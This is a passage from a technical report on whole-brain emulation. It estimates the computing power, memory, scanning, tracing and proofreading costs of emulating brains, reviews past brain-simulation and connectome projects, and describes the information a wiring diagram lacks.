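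Their total of 10^15 synapses is at the top of the plausible range, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain. The best count, 1.64 × 10^14, covers only the neocortex. With 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, the same calculation gives 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the misprinted figure happens to be close to a modern estimate.

Simulating synapses takes nearly all of this computation. Eugene Izhikevich, who designed one of the standard point-neuron models, counted the operations needed to simulate a neuron's cell body for one millisecond. The simplest spiking model took 5 operations, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, took 1,200. Simulating 10^11 cell bodies with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would therefore take only 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1% of the roadmap's figure for synapses.

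A compartment model divides each neuron into parts, each with its own voltage and ion currents. Modellers usually make a compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades along the fibre, and shorter where branches crowd together. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about one compartment per synapse, or 10^4 per neuron. They also assume 10,000 updates a second for each compartment, because ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, and 1,000 operations per update. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^11 × 10^4 × 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^22 FLOP/s. This may be ten times too high, because Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 operations covers a whole millisecond, or ten of these updates.

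Zanichelli and colleagues chose a much lighter compartment model for their detailed case, with five compartments per neuron. They estimate that emulating a human brain this way would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and published the underlying datasets in *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026). Synapses account for about 98% of this total, with eight operations for each of 1.7 × 10^14 synapses, 10,000 times a second. The neurons need only about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

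Most of the gap between 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^19 therefore comes from the number of compartments per neuron, which is 10,000 in the higher estimate and five in the lower. Some neuroscientists think two to five are enough in many situations, but nobody has shown this for a whole brain. Using a hundred compartments instead of five would raise the lower estimate only to about 2 × 10^19, because the neurons contribute so little to it.

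A bigger worry is that the detailed case leaves out neuromodulators, the brain's non-neuronal cells and all long-term changes to synapses. Without those synaptic changes, an emulation could not form new memories, so it would fall short of the roadmap's species-generic level. The estimate also covers only running a finished model. Fitting the model to data beforehand could take a great deal of computing too, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much. Simulating the body and its surroundings would add little to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of what emulating the brain would take.

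An event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, could need much less computing power. Human cortical neurons often average between half a spike and four spikes a second, so nothing arrives at a given synapse during most of the 10,000 steps in a second. Each update takes more operations, because the program must work out how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. If an update takes 100 operations and each synapse receives one spike a second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s and the whole brain needs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for the neurons.

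Sandberg and Bostrom had concluded that event-driven programs would be no faster than ordinary ones, which seems to contradict the 2025 estimate. The conclusions differ because they rest on different definitions of an ordinary program. The 2025 estimate starts from a program that updates every synapse at every step. The formula Sandberg and Bostrom used assumes a program that updates every neuron at every step but handles a synapse only when a spike arrives, so such a program already avoids the synapse updates that an event-driven one would skip.

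The roadmap also forecast when this much computing power would become available. The heading of its faster forecast describes it as what $1 million would buy, but the numbers start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, so it makes more sense as a forecast for the world's fastest supercomputer. Read that way, it predicted 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019, a speed the American machine Frontier reached in 2022. By 2024 the trend would have given 2 × 10^19, about twelve times what El Capitan delivers. xAI's Colossus cluster, built to train AI, could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s with its first 100,000 chips, but only in the low-precision arithmetic that suits such training.

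### Matching the brain's abilities with less

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, given the right software. That is about 14,000 times lower than the 2025 estimate for a detailed emulation. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

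The two numbers measure different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing it takes to match the brain's abilities by any method, whereas an emulation has to go through the brain's own steps, including the wasteful ones. A person who multiplies two long numbers in their head uses billions of neurons for many seconds, and a faithful emulation would have to simulate all of that activity, even though a pocket calculator gets the answer with a tiny fraction of the work.

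An older estimate by Moravec illustrates this kind of reasoning. He took the number of instructions a computer needs for basic visual processing like the retina's and scaled it up to the size of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom report his result as 10^14 instructions a second. The method doesn't model how the retina's cells work, and it assumes that equally efficient programs could do the work of the rest of the brain.

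Carlsmith also worked from the brain's parts. He estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. These operations only have to reproduce what a synapse contributes to the task. The estimate therefore differs from a similar calculation for an event-driven emulation, because it can leave out anything that doesn't affect performance, even if it helps make the person who they are.

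Carlsmith's figure is therefore more useful for building AI from scratch than for emulating a brain. It assumes "the right software", which a brain scan does not provide. To write that software, a programmer would have to understand the brain well enough to replace its methods with ones that need less computation, and emulation was supposed to make that understanding unnecessary. Somebody might eventually use a working emulation to find these shortcuts, but the first emulation would have to run without them.

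### Why memory limits more than arithmetic

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that processing speed would be a more serious problem than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now think memory is the more serious problem for brains the size of a mammal's. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has improved about threefold, but the speed at which chips read their memory has improved only 1.6-fold, and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also lagged. El Capitan does about 42,000 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

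A model of the mouse brain, for example, is limited more by memory than by processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it needs around 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single top-end graphics processor (GPU) can supply. But it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest GPU they list holds 288 gigabytes. Running the model would therefore take four to eight GPUs, mostly to store the synapses.

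For a human the effect is much larger. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, enough for four ordinary numbers, then 1.7 × 10^14 synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, or roughly 3 with an allowance for everything else. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing a human brain would take about 37,500 of them. An event-driven program would need fewer than 5,000 of these chips for its arithmetic, since each can do 67 trillion general-purpose operations per second.

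To fit the model onto 20,000 chips, its builders would have to shrink it to 1.6 petabytes. They could store each number less precisely or delete the weakest synapses, but nobody knows how many synapses a brain could lose before its behaviour changed. Modelling learning would take more storage, because a synapse that changes over hours or days needs extra numbers to record its recent history. If these doubled the storage for each synapse, the model would need nearly 70,000 chips.

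An ordinary program that updates every synapse at every step is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic. It has to read 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second, and an H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second. The reading would therefore take about nine million chips, compared with roughly 200,000 for the arithmetic. Event-driven programs avoid most of this reading, which is a stronger reason to use them than the arithmetic they save. They help less with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose voltages change continuously, or in a network with so many spikes that tracking them uses up the saving.

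One much larger memory figure is an error. The roadmap's list of published estimates ends with a compartment model that supposedly needs 1.12 × 10^28 bits, and Zanichelli and colleagues repeat this as the top of the range. But the assumptions listed beside it are 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. Three computers like El Capitan could hold that much, whereas no foreseeable machine could hold the published figure.

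Chips must also exchange messages at every step about which neurons have fired, and the whole machine has to wait for the slowest message. In a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 the overhead was 23%. A 2020 analysis found that memory speed and delays between chips were bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it covered, from point neurons to compartment models. Programmers reduce the traffic by placing connected neurons on the same chip. How well that would work for a human brain depends on its wiring, so Zanichelli and colleagues give no estimate for the links between chips.

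Neuromorphic computers, which are modelled partly on the brain, address both problems by putting small amounts of memory next to many simple processors. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is more than 1% of the neurons in a human brain but less than 0.1% of the synapses.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

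The best-known attempt to build a detailed brain model began in 2005, when the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. His team wanted to model mammalian brains in biological detail, beginning with a column of rat cortex. Its early model had about 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and 10^8 synapses, and ran on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors. In a 2009 talk, Markram said that a model of a human brain could follow within ten years.

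In the main result, published in *Cell* in 2015, Markram and his colleagues modelled about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Because they had no map of that tissue's wiring, they placed neurons of known shapes in a virtual volume, found points where the branches came close together, and used statistical rules to decide which of these became synapses. The model reproduced several patterns of activity seen in real tissue, including a switch between synchronised and irregular firing when the calcium level changed. It contained no individual rat's memories or skills, since its connections were not copied from an individual rat's brain.

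By then the European Union had committed far more money to the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a ten-year plan, an expected cost of about €1 billion and the simulation of a human brain as its most famous aim. Within a year hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow scientific approach. In 2015 the project dissolved the small executive committee that Markram led, and it increasingly focused on shared tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, new neuromorphic machines and a research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

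The missed deadline is good evidence against Markram's forecast but much weaker evidence against emulation. Neither project had a synapse-level scan of a whole mammalian brain, and nobody has one now. With a faster computer, the researchers could have run a larger model, but they would still have had to guess its wiring.

### Simulations on the scale of a brain

Other groups prioritised size. In 2005 Izhikevich used only 27 processors to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues in Sweden simulated a smaller network of more detailed neurons the next year. Tadashi Yamazaki's group in Japan modelled a human-sized cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Lu and colleagues in China then simulated as many neurons as there are in the whole brain. In 2025 Yamazaki and American colleagues used Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer,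 to run a model of the entire mouse cortex.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Time to compute one second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | Point | 50 days | The program generated it when needed |
| Djurfeldt, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments | 99 minutes | A theory of how cortex is organised |
| Yamazaki, cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 seconds | Probabilities from anatomical studies |
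| Lu, whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 seconds | MRI and PET scans |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | 32 seconds | Databases of cell types and regional links |

Izhikevich's run is less impressive once one knows that he saved memory by never storing the synapses. Whenever a neuron spiked, the program generated its connections again from a formula. An emulation would have to store the connections, because a particular person's wiring doesn't come from a formula.

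The cerebellum model was more realistic, and Yamazaki's group tested it on an eye reflex that keeps a moving scene steady. The firing rate of its Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, varied between 50 and 80 spikes a second, within the range of 20 to 100 recorded in animals. That range is broad, so many incorrectly wired models might also pass the test.

Lu and colleagues used 14,012 GPUs to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain but too few synapses. Its 47.8 trillion synapses are less than a third of the number in the neocortex alone. Each cortical neuron in the model received about 1,000 connections, compared with roughly 10,000 in a real brain. The team divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide and used scans to set how many neurons each cube held and how strongly it connected to the others. A cube of that size contains about two million neurons,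 and the scans could not show which neurons connected to which, so the program had to assign those connections.

They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of a person judging pictures. The correlation between the two was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the whole cortex. The model also predicted people's emotional ratings of pictures better than chance, with a correlation of about 0.66. These are good results for a model of blood-flow signals, but each signal averages over a huge number of neurons, and very different wiring inside a cube could produce the same average. In this field's terms, the model is a simulation of some large-scale brain activity, and it could not contain the memories of the person in the scanner.

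The Fugaku model has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons but models each one far more realistically. Its wiring is still statistical. It has about 2,900 synapses per neuron, compared with about 4,400 in the largest detailed map of mouse cortex, which covers a cubic millimetre of the visual area and contains 523 million synapses for some 120,000 neurons. The model also leaves out most of a mouse's neurons, because it covers only the cortex.

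Neuron counts are also a poor measure of progress because an emulation has to reproduce which neurons connect, how strongly, and how those connections change. An elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but a model with that many neurons would not necessarily behave like an elephant. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore count the percentage of neurons as only one of seven measures of a brain model. The others are wiring, cell types, plasticity, the realism of each neuron, neuromodulators and time resolution. No simulation so far scores highly on all their measures.

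In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a non-profit research centre in Seattle, judged that emulating a human brain would take roughly an entire data centre and was probably a few decades away. Companies already build data centres of about the right size for AI, so the computer may be ready long before there is an emulation to run on it. Even then, the institute expects scientists would have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the chemicals they release, both of which they would have to measure in the tissue itself.

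## Preserving, scanning and tracing a brain

A scan for emulation has to show every synapse and let researchers follow each neuron's branches along their full length. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres (nm) wide, but the gap between the two neurons at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nm, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nm across. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, specialists usually ask for voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, of 10 to 20 nm on each side. No existing method can image a whole living brain at this resolution. Researchers therefore preserve the brain chemically, cut it up or expand it, take millions of images, and trace the neurons through them with software.

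### Why scanning destroys the brain

An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 250 nm, because light waves spread as they pass through it. Tissue also scatters light, so even three-photon techniques, which use long-wavelength light to go deeper, typically reach only 1 to 1.3 mm into a brain. A human brain is about 93 mm high. Electron microscopes show much finer detail, but electrons barely penetrate tissue, so researchers have to cut a new surface or a very thin slice for each image. X-rays pass through thick samples, but the dose needed for such fine detail can damage even dead, hardened tissue.

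Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can scan the whole brain without harming it. Its signal comes from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water, and a voxel 10 nm wide holds 10^15 times fewer of them than a voxel 1 mm wide. The signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of scanning time, so an equally clear signal from the smaller voxel would take 10^30 times as long. Better magnets and detectors could close only a tiny part of that gap. A living brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath, and its synapses change during the scan. Non-destructive scanning may still be possible, but it would take a new kind of instrument.

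### Fixing and storing the tissue

Brain cells begin to swell and break down within minutes of losing their blood supply. To prevent this, researchers anaesthetise an animal and pump a fixative through its blood vessels, which kills it. The fixative is usually an aldehyde, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which bonds proteins together and holds the cells' structures in place. If a clot or a delay keeps the fixative from reaching a region in time, images of that region show swollen branches and broken membranes, and no later step can restore the lost detail.

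Fixed tissue still deteriorates over the years, partly because aldehydes do little to hold the fats in cell membranes. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to store a human brain until scanning becomes affordable. In 2015, Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy described a solution called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. Technicians fix the brain with glutaraldehyde, gradually replace much of its water with ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze, and cool it to about −135 °C. The brain becomes a glassy solid without ice crystals, and chemical change practically stops. Fixing the brain first also prevents most of the shrinkage that antifreeze causes in unfixed brains.

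Rabbit and pig brains that had gone through this process had well-preserved synapses in the samples examined after rewarming. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American non-profit, awarded the pig work its prize for preserving a large mammal's brain. These results are good evidence that wiring can survive storage, but weaker evidence about the brain's chemistry, because electron microscopy shows little of it. For a human, the fixative would have to enter the brain before death or very soon after, and no known treatment could revive the brain afterwards.

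### Cutting the brain up or swelling it

For electron microscopy, technicians soak the tissue in osmium, a heavy metal that makes membranes visible, and harden it in resin. Osmium seeps in by diffusion, so a piece twice as thick takes about four times as long to stain. Pieces 1 mm thick stain reliably, but in thicker ones the centre can stay pale, with membranes too faint to trace. *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 commentary in the journal *Cell*, lists staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly among the main hurdles to mapping a mouse brain.

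Technicians must first cut a large brain into slabs, and each cut can destroy some tissue. They then slice the slabs into sections 30 to 100 nm thick, or repeatedly image the face of a block and shave off a layer. An ion beam can remove layers as thin as 5 nm, which gives the most even resolution across all three dimensions, but it destroys each layer. Sections mounted on a wafer or tape survive, so researchers can image them again. If a section tears or goes missing, several thin axons may enter the gap on one side and several leave on the other, with nothing to show which ones connect.

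Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers infuse it with a gel, anchor its proteins to the gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water, which makes the gel swell and move the proteins apart. If the tissue expands sixteen-fold in each dimension, a 50 nm axon becomes 800 nm wide, large enough to see with a light microscope. Volume grows about 4,100 times, so a 1.2-litre human brain would fill nearly five cubic metres. Researchers usually expand sections 50 to 70 micrometres thick, which they still have to cut and later match up. Uneven swelling distorts the tissue, which researchers can detect by comparing images from before and after expansion.

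### Electrons, light and X-rays

| Method | Detail achieved in brain tissue | Speed | Molecular information | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | A few nm across each image; 5 to 100 nm in depth, depending on the layers | 100 to 200 million voxels a second per machine, or 3 to 6 mm³ a year at 10 nm | Very little | Lost sections, proofreading, costly machines |
| Expansion microscopy | About 20 nm across and 50 nm in depth | 17 million voxels a second, or 1.3 mm³ a year | More than 20 proteins in one sample, over repeated staining | Uneven swelling or staining; slow at full resolution |
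| X-ray microscopy | Below 40 nm in small samples; 300 nm in plans for a whole human brain | 1 mm³ a minute, but only at the coarser resolution | Little without special labels | Radiation damage; scarce facilities |

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but sample changes and maintenance reduce the average to 100 to 200 million. Nearly every existing synapse-level map comes from electron microscopy. However, its images are grey and mostly show the shapes of cells, so two synapses with different receptors can look the same.

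The expansion figures come from LICONN, a method that the Austrian institute ISTA developed with Google. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* describes how LICONN stains all proteins to make neurons traceable, and how the team used it to reconstruct nearly a million cubic microns of mouse cortex (about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre). The imaging took 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. Antibodies in the same sample marked which synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times faster and has imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but its resolution of 250 by 250 by 750 nm is far too coarse for tracing every neuron. Expansion would overtake electron microscopy if engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution.

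X-ray microscopes need far fewer cuts, because X-rays can penetrate several millimetres. The best results come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays. SYNAPSE, a consortium of about ten such facilities in Asia and the Pacific, plans to map a whole human brain at 300 nm. At its reported speed of 1 mm³ a minute, that would take a little over two years. The map would show cells and long-range fibres but not individual synapses. A map at 10 nm would need 27,000 times as many voxels, and each voxel would need a higher dose of radiation. Other researchers have seen individual synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples that were embedded in a radiation-resistant resin and kept at very low temperatures.

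### Alignment and tracing

Software next has to line up each image with its neighbours. A misalignment makes many cells appear to jump sideways at once. Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that misalign as few as 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, an axon 1 mm long, which crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nm apart, would pass through about 30 misalignments, any of which could make the software lose track of it.

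A neural network trained on hand-traced examples then groups the voxels into cells. It can make a split error, which breaks one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, which joins parts of different neurons. Splits often leave a fragment that ends abruptly and has no cell body. A merge is easy to spot if it produces a neuron with two cell bodies, but not if it attaches a stray piece of axon to the wrong cell. In an emulation, splits would remove some of the person's connections and merges would add false ones.

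Even rare tracing errors add up over a long axon. If the software loses an axon at random once in every 100,000 images, the chance of following it correctly through N images is (1 − 1/100,000)^N. With one image every 20 nm, that is 61% for an axon 1 mm long but less than 1% for one of 10 mm. Some human axons are much longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

### Proofreading

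People have to find and correct these errors, and until recently this took far more labour than any other step. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that proofreading the map took 33 person-years of work by 287 researchers and many volunteers. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 28 minutes for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Mammalian neurons are larger and more branched. In the largest mouse dataset, correcting just the local part of one axon from a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron, takes about 40 hours.

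In the largest human sample, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours proofreading each neuron. At that rate, all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. The total could be higher, because most neurons in the sample extend beyond its edges and the reviewers corrected only the parts inside. It could also be lower, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small. If each neuron took 40 hours, the rate for mouse neurons, the 16 billion in the cortex alone would take 640 billion hours.

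Automation is quickly reducing proofreading time. In 2025 researchers at Google introduced PATHFINDER, which proposes many ways to join fragments and uses a second neural network to check whether each result is shaped like a plausible neuron. It increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. If that held for a human brain, 300 billion hours would fall to about 3.6 billion, which is still 1.8 million person-years. *Probe-EM* (2026), a newer tracing method, reports a 33.4% saving in manual proofreading time. Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that many specialists expect to solve proofreading soon. That seems reasonable, because the work is entirely digital and every correction provides training data. However, software trained on typical neurons may "correct" a real but unusual one, which is a risk for emulation because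 unusual wiring may be part of what makes a person an individual.

Another approach is to label the neurons so that software can tell them apart. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, which serves as a barcode. Software can match two pieces of a neuron by their barcodes even across a gap of hundreds of microns. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with single-colour labelling.

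A human brain would need more proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, 25 of them give 2^25, or 34 million, barcodes. About 2,400 of the brain's 80 billion neurons would share each barcode, which is mainly a problem when two connected neurons have the same one. If each neuron connects to 5,000 others, roughly 8 × 10^10 × 5,000 / (3.4 × 10^7), or 12 million, neurons would be connected to one with the same barcode. With only 18 proteins, the number would be 1.5 billion. The viruses also have to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better ones reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. Because only living cells can make the proteins, a person's brain would have to be genetically altered while they were alive, and barcoding could not help with a brain already in storage.

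### What researchers have mapped so far

| Animal | Part imaged at synaptic resolution | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system | 302 | Complete; about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly larva | Whole brain | 3,016 | Complete |
| Female fruit fly | Whole brain | About 140,000 | Complete (2024) |
| Male fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | About 166,000 | Complete (2026) |
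| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain | At least 70,000 | Software has traced it; proofreading continues |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700 proofread by January 2025 |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 104 proofread in the first release |

The original worm map, published in 1986, combined sections from several animals. Its makers traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Mapping the female fly's brain required 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

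The male fly map is the most complete for an animal of that size. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a seamless map of one animal's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It includes the pathways the brain uses to control the legs and wings, which a map of the brain alone cuts off. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* called it the largest brain map to date when Google and its partners published the finished work in September 2026.

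No one has finished the connectome of a vertebrate brain. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a behaving larval zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain. Schons reported that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026, but *Catena*, a September 2026 paper on tracing software, still listed only partial volumes for vertebrates.

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick called it impossible to map the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and record the firing of all its neurons (Princeton University, 2025). The MICrONS Consortium (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close. It recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse watching videos, then reconstructed the wiring of the same tissue, which contains more than 200,000 cells of all kinds. But software did most of the tracing,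 and people have corrected it for less than 2% of the neurons.

The human sample came from an operation for epilepsy. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* compares its size to half a grain of rice, and the images of it take up 1.4 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues give the sample's share of a whole brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the brain's volume at 1.2 million mm³, so one cubic millimetre is about 0.00008% of it. The first figure is therefore close, and the second is about 80 times too small.

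Two American projects, one led by Harvard and the other by the Allen Institute, are working on mouse volumes ten times as large. The Harvard project covers the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes it as a test of whether the method could scale to a whole mouse brain. Changes in government funding affected the project in 2025, though the technical work appears to have continued. Neither group seems to have published a finished map by late 2026. A volume of 10 mm³ would be only 2% of a mouse brain.

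### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

One millimetre is 100,000 times 10 nm, so a cubic millimetre contains 100,000³, or 10^15, voxels measuring 10 nm on each side. The table assumes two bytes per voxel and an electron microscope that scans an average of 200 million voxels a second all year round.

| | 1 mm³ | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
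| Voxels | 10^15 | 5 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Raw data | 2 petabytes | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| After 128-fold compression | 16 terabytes | 8 petabytes | 19 exabytes |
| Microscope-years | 0.16 | 80 | 190,000 |

By an optimistic estimate, twenty microscopes could scan a mouse brain in four years, although nobody has done so. Zanichelli and colleagues also extrapolate from the Allen Institute's plans that it would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Scaled up by volume, a human brain would take about half a million microscope-years. Expansion microscopy would take longer at LICONN's current speed, about 900,000 microscope-years, but it uses much cheaper machines.

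Storage looks more manageable. The raw data from one human brain would fill about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, which was roughly 16 zettabytes. Compression by a factor of 128, which one method has achieved on electron microscope images without harming the tracing, would reduce this to the scale of the largest data centres. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 after compression, which is less than the several petabits a second that the detectors at CERN's particle collider already produce before filtering. However, compression may discard detail that later turns out to matter for the model.

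### What a map would cost

In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Imaging would take 20 machines about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, or nearly three hours per neuron. E11 Bio (2024) adapted Wellcome's figures and added $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically. It says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but the share calculated from its figures is 86% to 95%.

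Schons now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and automated proofreading, though later in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions. At LICONN's present speed, about 75 standard microscopes could do the imaging in five years, so the budget is not absurd. But the plan depends on expanding and labelling a whole mouse brain evenly, which nobody has done at this resolution. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with the methods of the time.

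The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map, in today's money, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mammalian neurons cost more to map because they are much larger than those of a fish larva or fly. For rodents, proofreading alone costs up to about $1,000 per neuron. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To do it for $1 billion, researchers would have to bring the cost down to about one cent per neuron.

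Schons estimates that the first human map would cost roughly $100 billion, by multiplying the mouse cost by 1,000. That multiplier is close to the ratio of neurons, but imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Scaling Wellcome's imaging estimate by volume gives $480 billion to $720 billion, excluding tracing. Cheaper microscopes could reduce this a great deal, but automated proofreading would not reduce it, so cutting and imaging will become the main expense if automated proofreading succeeds.

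### How to tell whether a scan is complete

Sandberg and Bostrom consider a scan complete if it contains enough information to infer function from structure. Whether any static map can meet that test is a question for the modelling step, but researchers can first check the map for gaps and errors. They could count missing sections and badly preserved regions, then pick neurons at random and have independent tracers reconstruct them from the raw images. The selection has to be random because proofreaders tend to start with the neurons they find most interesting. Barcodes would provide a separate check, since two pieces of the same neuron should carry the same barcode.

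Researchers can also look for errors by comparing individuals of the same species, since worm and fly brains are similar enough that an odd connection may be a mistake. This works less well for a person whose memories the emulation is meant to preserve, because the connections that differ from other people's may be the ones that matter. If the scan missed something, researchers can re-examine only the tissue they have kept, and some imaging methods leave none.

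## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

To turn a connectome into a running model, researchers must add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and those rules need numbers that are mostly missing from the images used to map the wiring. How much this matters seems to vary between animals. Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm. In the fruit fly, though, models built mainly from wiring have correctly predicted the results of new experiments.

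### What the wiring leaves out

The most basic fact missing from a wiring diagram is whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Software can often guess from electron microscope images which chemical a synapse releases, but the effect also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors. Glutamate, for example, excites some fly neurons and inhibits others. The strength of a connection is also uncertain. Without measurements, modellers usually make the reasonable guess that ten synapses between two neurons form a connection twice as strong as five.

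Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms cross the membrane. The mix of channels determines how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes, so two neurons with the same shape and connections could respond differently to the same input, one with a single spike and the other with a long burst.

| Missing information | What goes wrong without it | Where else it could come from |
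|---|---|---|
| Sign of each synapse | The model excites neurons that it should inhibit | The synapse's appearance, or labels for its receptors |
| Strength of each synapse | Signals die out or spread too far | Synapse counts and sizes, or recordings |
| Ion channels | Neurons spike too much, too little or at the wrong time | Electrode recordings from each type of cell |
| Gap junctions, which pass current directly between cells | Some connections are absent | Sharper images, or protein labels |
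| Neuromodulators and other signals outside synapses | The model cannot switch between states such as hunger and sleep | Gene activity, or sensors in living brains |
| Rules of plasticity | The model cannot learn, or learns the wrong things | Repeated measurements in living tissue |

Expansion microscopy can so far label only a small share of the molecules involved. The worm alone makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein fragments that neurons release as signals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experimenters have found 461 pairings of a worm peptide with a receptor it activates. It may be more practical to measure each type of cell thoroughly once and give every neuron of that type the same properties.

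### The worm after four decades

An ordinary home computer can run a model of the worm's 302 neurons, so computing power has not held researchers back. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. The project had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to estimate the rest from related channels in other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but it does not yet learn or find food by smell.

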